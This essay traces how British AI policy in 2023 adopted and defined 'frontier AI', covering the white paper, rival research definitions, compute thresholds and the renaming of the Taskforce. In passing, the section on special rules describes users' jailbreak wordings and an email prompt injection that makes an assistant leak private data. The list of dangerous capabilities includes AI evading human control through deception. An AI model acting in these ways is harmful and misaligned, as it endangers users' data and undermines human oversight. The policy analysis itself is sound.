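# How British government policy adopted and defined "frontier AI"

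## British AI policy and its vocabulary in early 2023

"Frontier AI" is the name that the British government gave in 2023 to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Until then its officials had mostly spoken of "foundation models", a much wider class defined by how developers build a model and what other people can make from it, rather than by how capable it is compared with its rivals. When a government writes rules for AI developers, its choice of term helps determine which developers the rules bind. In March 2023, however, British ministers planned to regulate the uses of AI, sector by sector, rather than the models themselves.

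### The technical terms

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October 2023, describes how developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word. Its predictions are random at first, but the training process adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical settings, until it predicts the next word better than people do. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, curated set of examples to suit it to a particular task or make it behave as the developer wants. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a large language model called GPT-4 in March 2023. Learning to predict words enabled GPT-4 to translate, summarise documents and write working computer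 code, though not always reliably.

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data at scale that can be adapted to many different tasks. GPT-4 is one example, and the word "foundation" fits because other organisations have built products on it. *What is a foundation model?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) lists among these products Microsoft's Bing Chat, a digital assistant for blind people from Be My Eyes, and Khanmigo, a tutor for schoolchildren from the educational charity Khan Academy. OpenAI, which trains the model, is the developer, and Khan Academy, which uses it in a product, is a deployer. Most foundation models of the time were language models, but developers had trained some for vision or robotics.

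Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, though it can do them better than any general system. The London company DeepMind built AlphaFold, for example, to predict the structures of proteins. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, but it has predicted the structure of almost every protein known to science.

General-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks. Gato, another DeepMind system, plays games, captions pictures, chats and controls a robot arm. The Ada Lovelace Institute treated "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" as names for much the same thing. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, people often used "foundation model", "large language model" and "generative AI" interchangeably, although the terms differ. Generative AI is any system that produces content such as text or images. Some of these systems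 are narrow, such as the many photo filters that use a technique which dates from 2014 and does not rely on foundation models.

Training compute is the number of calculations computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run in seconds. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds) perform 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. FLOPS means floating-point operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed.

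The UK government reported in the discussion paper that the compute developers used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade. Most of this compute goes to pre-training, when a model acquires most of its core abilities. Policymakers are interested in the figure because models get better at predicting text, by a fairly regular amount, as developers add compute and data. But the figure is only a rough guide to what models can do, because better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year, and nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a larger training run would produce.

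### Where "foundation model" came from

The term "foundation model" comes from an August 2021 report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) applied it to any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. In self-supervision, training exercises are generated automatically from the data, for instance by blanking out a word in a sentence for the model to supply, so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand. The report's examples were GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model; BERT, a language model on which Google's search engine had come to depend; and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images together with text.

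The Stanford group rejected "language model" as too narrow. Most of the famous examples in 2021 handled language, but CLIP also handled images, and researchers were already applying similar methods to speech, protein sequences and organic molecules. The group expected this to spread. It also rejected "pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" because they name techniques, mean little to people outside machine learning, and don't convey that almost all the leading language systems were now adapted from a handful of models.

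"General-purpose model" was a closer fit, but Bommasani and colleagues rejected it because it doesn't convey that these models are unfinished. They described a foundation model as a common base from which other people make task-specific systems. The word "foundation" also served as a warning that a fault in the base passes to everything built on it. The group stressed that they could not yet say whether these models were trustworthy foundations.

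This definition does not depend on how capable a model is. BERT and GPT-4 both meet it, and so would a modest university model if it were trained broadly enough and others could adapt it. Researchers wanted that breadth because they were describing a new way of building AI. The definition is less useful to a government that wants to single out a few very powerful models, but the British government was not yet trying to do that in early 2023.

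### The white paper of March 2023

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace Britain's approach of regulating AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, back to 2018, when the public worried mainly about biased algorithms and social media. A July 2022 policy paper developed the approach in more detail. ChatGPT appeared that November and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), which set out the government's policy and invited comment on it.

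The March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* defined AI by two characteristics, "adaptivity" and "autonomy". Adaptivity means that a system works from patterns it has inferred from data, which people often cannot discern, and may draw inferences its programmers did not foresee. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without the express intent or continuing control of a person. Officials chose these characteristics because they make AI difficult to regulate. An adaptive system is hard to explain, and it is hard to say who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm. A customer-service chatbot has both characteristics because it learns to reply from huge collections of human speech and produces its replies with little supervision.

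This definition is deliberately loose. Because the government planned no blanket rules for particular technologies, it reasoned that it did not need "rigid legal definitions", which would soon go out of date. The argument is sound under that policy, but once a government wants to place duties on the makers of one kind of model, someone has to be able to tell whether a given model is of that kind.

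In place of new rules the white paper offered five principles for regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The principles had no statutory force at first. Ministers expected to legislate later to make regulators "have due regard" to them, but said they might drop this plan if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. They ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and hinder the existing expert bodies.

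The case for regulating AI by use is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Officials also did not want to label whole sectors as high-risk, because some uses within them, such as an AI system that spots superficial scratches on machinery in a power station, pose little risk. This reasoning works well for narrow AI. A loan-scoring model only scores loans, so the financial regulator can oversee all of its uses.

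Officials recognised that foundation models fit less well, and gave them their own section in the white paper. The government had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British capability in the field. The white paper defined a foundation model as a type of AI model "trained on a vast quantity of data" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This is recognisably the Stanford definition, with the small error of replacing "broad" data with a "vast quantity" of data, which is a different property. Elsewhere the white paper described foundation models as "an emerging type of general purpose AI", using a phrase that the Stanford group had rejected as a name. Neither departure mattered much at the time, because the list of terms carried a note that these were not meant as legal definitions.

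The supply chain made foundation models difficult to regulate. A small number of organisations develop the models and many more build them into products, so any defect in a model could quickly reach all of those products. Researchers did not agree on how the models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. Some developers kept close control of their models while others released them openly for anyone to modify. Because large language models have many uses, they were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

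### One model in a bank, a hospital and a school

Suppose a developer trains a language model that occasionally misplaces a decimal point. A bank uses the model to answer customers' questions about loans, and it quotes a wrong interest rate. A hospital uses a product built on the model to help doctors with prescriptions, and it suggests ten times the proper dose. A school uses another product built on the model as a mathematics tutor, and a pupil learns to calculate percentages incorrectly.

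A bank, a hospital and a school may all use products built on an AI model with the same weakness, but different bodies oversee them. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank. If the hospital's software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must satisfy the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. In England, Ofsted inspects the school but does not license the software it buys. Each body can examine the use of AI in its own sector, and may well do so competently. The bank may then check every figure its chatbot quotes, and the hospital may withdraw its product, but neither step fixes the model. Only the developer can retrain it, and none of the three bodies oversees the developer, so the next firm to build on the model starts with the same weakness.

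One regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does have authority over developers, because the data protection law it enforces covers personal data in the training of a model as well as in its use. That authority does not extend to flaws unrelated to personal data, such as a weakness in arithmetic. The white paper also left regulators free to issue guidance, and even requirements, to developers of large language models, but only within their existing powers, as the government did not anticipate extending any regulator's remit.

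Some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that "large swathes" of the British economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, which left it unclear who would scrutinise AI there, Computer Weekly reported in *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Ritchie and colleagues quote a House of Lords speech in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained of "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

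In the white paper, the UK government said that specific measures on foundation models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. On liability, it warned that placing too much responsibility on businesses that use AI would deter them from adopting it, and that placing too much on foundation model developers, for uses they did not choose, would hamper innovation. Some respondents to the 2022 policy paper had argued instead that rules aimed at foundation models might help competition, because the developers are often large companies and the rules would ease the burden on smaller firms downstream. The government replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors, but this does little to address faults that arise before a model enters any sector.

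In a few lines of a case study in the white paper, officials suggested one measure that would have applied directly to developers. The government might monitor the compute used to train large language models, which is easier to assess than data or talent, and this "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Officials added that the measure might become less useful if development became increasingly open-source, and asked respondents whether compute was a useful tool for governing foundation models. The suggestion departed from the rest of the white paper because developers would have to report a large enough model regardless of its later use. It would also have divided foundation models by size, but the case study gave neither a threshold nor a name for the models above it.

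## Where the term "frontier AI" came from

AI policy researchers also needed a name for the most powerful models. By July 2023 they had published two definitions of the AI "frontier" that cover different models.

### Uses before 2023

Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, looked for early uses of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary, a newspaper archive and a database of academic articles. The dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it recorded "frontier" as an adjective for work at the cutting edge of research or technology, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. In the newspaper archive, the full phrase appeared around 2018, often in Chinese sources. China Daily reported in March 2018 that Wan Gang, the Chinese science minister, wanted a new generation of experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine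 wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The academic database held only nine articles with the phrase, the earliest being a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese researchers.

In these examples, "frontier" describes research and does not suggest danger. None of the writers used it for a class of models that a regulator might treat differently. The search cannot show who coined the phrase, because newspapers and journals leave out most of what companies and think tanks write for themselves. Nerlich noted that the question needed more research.

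### A frontier measured by capability

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack computer networks or help someone acquire a weapon. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They expected the near-term risk of such harms to be concentrated in the newest and most capable general-purpose models, so they needed a way to identify those models.

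"Model evaluation for extreme risks" "loosely" defined the frontier as models that are both "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and different from other models in their scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. These conditions matter because a model that can do more things can do more harmful things, and because researchers understand an unfamiliar model less well.

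Suppose the three best existing models score 80, 84 and 88 on an agreed set of tests, an average of 84. A new model with an unusual design that scores 86 is at the frontier. A near copy of the model that scored 88 is not, because it is too similar to an existing model, even though it could do as much harm.

The hard part of this example is agreeing on a set of tests. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that calculating "average capabilities" would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. If one tester gives most weight to programming and another to chemistry, the same model can fall on either side of the threshold. Shevlane and colleagues also did not put a number on "close to".

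This looseness mattered little in a paper about testing, because the term served only to identify which models developers should test. The tests would then determine whether a given model was dangerous. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions.

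### A frontier defined by danger

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made danger part of the definition. It applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to ...", taking the meaning of "foundation model" from the 2021 Stanford report. Seven people worked on both papers, so the change came from a different purpose rather than a rival group. The July paper was about what governments should regulate, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wanted any rules to have a clear connection with public safety.

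They gave four examples of capabilities that would count:

- letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" admitted uncertainty about where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous", but took the view that no foundation model then in use had crossed it.

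The definition therefore depends heavily on how "could" is read. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word because they wanted developers to take precautions before anybody knew what a model was able to do, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. But in a weak sense, a model "could" be dangerous if nobody has ruled it out, which is true of a great many models. In an appendix they used a stricter phrase, under which there must be "good reason to believe" that the model could have such capabilities. This requires some evidence, though they did not say how much.

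The two definitions can classify the same model differently. A model that enough rivals have overtaken no longer meets the May definition, from Shevlane and colleagues, but it still meets the July definition, from *Frontier AI Regulation*, if it could cause severe harm. A leading model that tests had convincingly shown to be harmless would meet only the May definition. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who brief policymakers, pointed out this mismatch. It used "frontier" for the few most advanced models at a given time, and noted that a future model could be behind the leaders when it appeared and still meet the July definition.

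The May sense is closer to ordinary English, in which something well behind the leaders is not at the frontier. According to the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, courts in many jurisdictions give the terms in a law their widely shared ordinary meaning, so a judge might not read "frontier AI" as specialists do. A legislature that wanted the danger-based meaning would have to write that definition into the law.

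Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. They discussed an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The harm from such systems is intended, or at least foreseeable, so they argued that existing laws should already forbid people to build them and that legislators should urgently fill any gaps. It is also easier to hold a developer liable when the developer knew what the model was for. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a narrow but severe threat would still count as frontier AI.

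This reasoning works for a system built to design poisons. It is weaker for the drug-discovery example, because such a system has an innocent purpose until somebody reverses its goal. Its developer may be no more able to foresee misuse than the developer of a chatbot.

### Why special rules

Anderljung and colleagues considered sector-by-sector regulation valuable but insufficient for frontier AI. They gave three reasons that together directly challenge the approach of the March white paper.

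"Frontier AI Regulation" calls the first regulatory problem "the Unexpected Capabilities Problem". A developer can release a model without knowing everything it can do. Larger training runs improve a language model's predictions steadily, but its ability at a particular task can jump suddenly. Researchers had seen such jumps in tasks as different as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, they found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and that a model performs much better when it can use a calculator or a search engine.

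Some researchers call the sudden jumps a "mirage" created by the way testers mark answers. Suppose a model is doing sums with ten-digit answers, and its chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, rises from 80 to 95 per cent. If the tester gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the score jumps from about 11 per cent (0.8<sup>10</sup>) to about 60 per cent (0.95<sup>10</sup>), although the underlying skill has improved by much less. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. That is a fair point about harm, but finer measures might still give regulators some warning.

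Their second reason was that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users had repeatedly found wordings that got round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an innocent-looking email may contain text that causes an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to a stranger. Better safeguards may not solve the problem entirely, because whether an output is harmful can depend on facts the developer never sees, such as whether a persuasive paragraph will be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

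The third reason was proliferation. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its weights, or parameters. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. In March a group at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that such imitations do not match the original.

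Anderljung and colleagues listed five cases of proliferation, two of which concern narrow systems: a generator of photorealistic faces and the protein model AlphaFold 2, which other researchers reproduced in about two years. Rapid copying is evidently not unique to foundation models. The argument for special rules depends on how the problems combine. If a developer releases a model openly and somebody later finds that it can help make a pathogen, the developer cannot recall the copies. Bank and hospital regulators can do little either, because the people most likely to misuse the model are criminals or hostile states rather than firms they supervise.

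Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during a model's development. They proposed safety standards, duties to report to a regulator, and enforcement, which might include requiring a licence to release or even train a frontier model. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

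### The problem of a legal definition

Regulation needs a more precise definition than research does, because a developer who might need a licence has to know whether the rule applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that when a definition is vague, some firms do more than the law requires out of caution, while others break it by accident and face punishment. Anderljung and colleagues said that their own definition was not precise enough for regulation.

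The group also disagreed about how to define frontier AI. The danger-based definition is circular, because the proposed rules would make developers assess whether a model is dangerous, yet someone must make at least a rough assessment of danger to know whether the rules apply. Some members therefore preferred to define frontier AI by the developer's aim of creating new and broad capabilities. A regulator might then cover any model trained with more compute than the systems already on the market, without first judging whether it is dangerous. The rules would then catch some models that pose no severe risk. This alternative is close to the sense that Shevlane and colleagues had given "frontier" in May.

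Appendix A, on legal definitions, begins with what a definition must achieve. The general requirements come from earlier work by Jonas Schuett, a member of the group. A definition should cover everything that needs regulation and nothing else. It should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. For frontier AI, the group added that developers should be able to tell whether a model falls under the rules before training it. This is difficult if the definition depends on how dangerous a model is, because its capabilities cannot be tested before it is trained.

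*Concepts in advanced AI governance* gives two examples of legislators choosing a poor proxy for the thing they care about. In the 1990s, American export controls covered "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times in a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a nuclear weapon that would travel through space without technically entering orbit.

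Anderljung and colleagues then examine the definition part by part in Appendix A, starting with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". An expert regulator could keep a list of these capabilities and revise it as the technology changed. But the list might prove too rigid, or the regulator might keep lengthening it until it overburdened developers, and developers still could not use it to work out which planned models to report. Legislators could restrain the regulator by naming factors it must weigh, such as how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how much the model adds to existing danger. Anderljung and colleagues thought estimating these factors would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

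"Foundation model" is also hard to define in law, because the definition would need to say how broad the training data must be. The group suggested that data is broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. An archive of the public web would qualify, but weather records would not. A music generator would not count as a foundation model because it has few uses. Most real cases are less clear, so a regulator might instead list particular designs, or behaviours such as answering questions competently on many subjects. The group found none of these options fully satisfying.

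The hardest component is telling in advance that a planned model could be dangerous. One option is a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an illustration, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then and would cost around $100 million or more. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would take about 32 years to reach it.

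A compute threshold is simple and objective, and developers plan their training runs carefully enough to know in advance whether they will cross it. Anyone who can afford to cross it can probably afford to comply with the rules. Compute also correlates, though imperfectly, with the breadth of what models can do.

The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that algorithms improve. The compute needed for a given performance might halve each year, roughly the rate the British government later reported. If Parliament set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer could then match the original performance three years later with an eighth as much compute, 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and escape the rule. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula. With annual halving, it would be 10<sup>26</sup> × 2<sup>−*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years. They proposed basing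 the adjustment on how new models perform in standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. A regulator would then have to choose the tests, which would bring back some of the judgement that a fixed threshold avoids.

Developers could also split the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold, and publishes it. Another company then trains it further with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model has used 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total, but neither company has crossed the threshold on its own. To address this, the group proposed some light requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

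The other option in the appendix would regulate only models expected to outperform the most capable model that testers have shown to be safe. If that model lacks dangerous capabilities, models expected to perform worse should lack them too, so regulators could exempt them. The exempt group would grow as regulators learned more.

It is hard to know which models "should perform worse". Suppose that model A used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and passed every test. Model B uses only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but its developer has found an algorithm that gets twice as much out of each operation, so B's training is equivalent to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of A's. A regulator who compared only compute would wrongly exempt B. To do better, the regulator would need details of data and algorithms that are commercially sensitive and hard to interpret. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a model may be risky simply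 because it is different, and cited the May definition, which includes novelty as a condition.

Their own account of unexpected capabilities raises a further problem. They wrote that it is nearly impossible to test a foundation model for every task at which it might excel. If so, a regulator can seldom be sure that a model is "known to be safe", and a mistake about one model would affect every weaker model exempted on that basis.

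"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023, made no firm recommendation on how to define the term. It said that any workable definition would probably cover too much, and suggested clear exemptions to protect small companies and universities, such as one for all models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That figure was only an example in an appendix, though legislators have since written compute thresholds into law.

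### The wording of companies and the White House

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, seven American companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about safety testing, security and openness. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to surpass those the document lists, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described the targets as general-purpose models, but the White House document does not require generality, and its list also includes the image generator DALL-E 2.

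"Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a model is released. Suppose one company releases a model better than GPT-4 in December and a rival matches it in January. Both models are in scope under the July reading, but the rival's is out of scope under the release-day reading because it is no more powerful than the leader. The list of named models supports the July reading but does not settle the question. The document also gives no method for measuring "overall more powerful".

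Five days later Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines "frontier models" as large-scale models that can do many different tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every deployed model, because a deployed model is itself an existing model. No company could then meet the forum's requirement that members develop and deploy frontier models. The founders presumably meant models that are more capable than any existing model when they are released.

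| Wording | What makes a model "frontier" | Is danger part of the definition? | Does it cover GPT-4 in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Close to or above the average of the best models, and different from others | No | Very probably |
| Anderljung and colleagues | A highly capable foundation model that could be severely dangerous | Yes | Probably not |
| White House | A generative model more powerful than the current industry frontier | No | No |
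| Frontier Model Forum | More capable than the most advanced existing models, at many tasks | No | Not on a literal reading |

The White House wording limited the companies' promises to future models. The companies promised to have people attack these models in search of flaws, to guard unreleased weights and to publish reports on what the models could do. The promises did not cover GPT-4, then the most capable model that most people could use. Anderljung and colleagues had also looked mainly to the next generation, but they thought self-regulation was probably insufficient even for the leading models of the day.

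### The charge that industry chose the category

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, whom Nerlich describes as a champion of responsible AI, wrote that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" for its upcoming AI safety summit. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risks, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had a few contributors from OpenAI but more from elsewhere.

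Stilgoe's claim about who coined the term is weak. Newspapers were using the phrase by 2018, and Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier of AI two months before the July paper, in work led by Google DeepMind rather than OpenAI. But his more important claim was that industry had set the agenda, which does not depend on who used the phrase first.

AI companies had a large part in the research. Of the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The July paper had a wider range of contributors. Eight of the 24 listed a link with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Four belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation founded in 2018, and one to the Centre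 for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The others came mostly from universities and policy institutes, with two from a law firm. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. According to a note on the first page, neither the contributors nor their employers necessarily endorsed everything in it.

A list of employers does not establish who proposed the definition or why, and the content of the July paper is mixed evidence. Its contributors called for government intervention and discussed licences that would bind the companies some of them worked for. But a licence can suit a large company if it keeps smaller rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences and that regulation can strengthen established firms.

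They also described the danger Stilgoe had in mind, known as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Because private companies hold much of the expertise on advanced AI, there is "an ongoing risk" that rules based on their advice will favour them "to the detriment of society". The group recommended independent expertise, the involvement of a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. They also wanted governments to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before acting on any of their proposals. These recommendations provide a standard for judging a government that takes up the idea.

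Companies had practical reasons to like the term. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The guide to terminology for policy work noted that industry seemed to have settled on "frontier", so anyone who used it might appear sympathetic to industry. It also noted that the word had pleasant associations with discovery and had succeeded in Washington before, as the name of John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" programme. The word reminded one person consulted for the guide of American expansion and colonialism. The guide still recommended the term for work on the most advanced models of the moment, because it described them well.

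Several of the researchers later worked with the British government. Jade Leung, who contributed to both papers while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of AISI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who worked on the May paper, joined the government's AI taskforce. The government also chose him for the panel of eight experts who commented on its October 2023 discussion paper, along with Paul Christiano, who contributed to the May paper, and Sara Hooker, who contributed to the July paper. The government stated that the discussion paper did not represent the panel's views.

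These appointments show that officials had access to the researchers, but not that the researchers influenced the government's choice of words. A shared phrase is better evidence of that influence. On 10 July 2023, Anderljung, Schuett and Robert Trager published a summary of their paper on GovAI's website that referred to capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". That September, as Nerlich noticed, the government used the same phrase to explain its taskforce's new name.

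## How officials replaced "foundation models" with "frontier AI" in 2023

Ministers had been using the word "frontier" for three months when they renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce in September 2023. The word entered official language through announcements about the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for that November. Until September, announcements about the Taskforce still used "foundation models".

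### From April to September

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce's work was to be mainly economic. It would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", partly because they thought businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

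The broad term "foundation models" suited this plan. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes may need only a cheap model that is somewhat less capable than the best. A country that wants an AI industry needs firms that build on models as well as firms that train them.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. According to the government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The announcement also called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose chief executives Sunak had met in May, "the three most advanced frontier AI labs". This is the earliest known official British use of "frontier" in this sense, but there may be earlier ones, because Nerlich searched newspapers and academic articles rather than government papers.

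The June announcement did not define "frontier", and the word "including" suggests that frontier systems were to be one topic among several. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared a month later, so officials cannot have taken the word from the published paper, though they may have taken their September definition from it. Shevlane and colleagues had published an account of the frontier in May.

On 18 June, eleven days after announcing the summit, the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, went back to the term "foundation models" and did not use "frontier". It explained foundation models as "general-purpose AI systems trained on massive data sets".

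The Taskforce took up safety nearly twelve weeks before it changed its name. Safety research was to be a key focus in the months before the summit, and AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Ritchie and colleagues connect the turn towards safety with the appointment of Hogarth, who had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training runs larger than GPT-4's.

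Hogarth soon began using the newer word. In July an Ada Lovelace Institute explainer named him among the people in government who spoke of "frontier models". On 24 August, Bletchley Park (2023), the wartime codebreaking centre, announced that it would host the summit, with talks on the safe development of "frontier AI technology". On 4 September the UK government announced five objectives for the event. Three of them referred to "frontier AI", and the announcement did not mention foundation models.

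The Taskforce took its new name three days later, the same day Hogarth published his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Ministers told Parliament about the change on 19 September in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the summit's scope, is dated 25 September on its government web page.

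| Date in 2023 | Document | Words for the models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Announcement of the Taskforce | "Foundation models"; no "frontier" |
| 7 June | Announcement of the summit | "Frontier systems"; no "foundation models" |
| 18 June | Appointment of Ian Hogarth | "Foundation models"; no "frontier" |
| 24 August | Choice of Bletchley Park | "Frontier AI technology" |
| 4 September | Objectives of the summit | "Frontier AI"; no "foundation models" |
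| 7 September | Hogarth's progress report and the renaming | "Frontier AI" |
| 19 September | Written statement to Parliament | Both terms |
| 25 September | Introduction to the summit | "Frontier AI", with "foundation model" in the glossary |

### The reason officials gave

Before announcing the new name, Hogarth argued that AI systems may add to risks as they become more capable. A system that gets closer to human ability at writing software could increase threats to cybersecurity, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase threats to biosecurity. He wrote that somebody neutral has to test for these dangers, or the companies will be "marking their own homework". He then said the Taskforce was changing its name "given these potentially significant frontier risks". He gave no further explanation, and his report did not mention the old name.

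This is a reasonable argument for dropping "foundation model", because Hogarth was worried about danger that grows with capability, and a model does not have to be especially capable to count as a foundation model. But it is a weak argument for "frontier", which he had already used to describe the risks, because the same reasoning would also have supported "Advanced AI Taskforce".

Other official explanations added little. In that day's press release, excerpted in North East Technology Park's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the government said that the group would focus on "Frontier AI", particularly systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security. O'Callaghan (2023), in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, reported that the name had changed to reflect this focus. Ministers told Parliament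 that they were "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The word "acknowledging" implies that the role came before the name, which fits the events of June.

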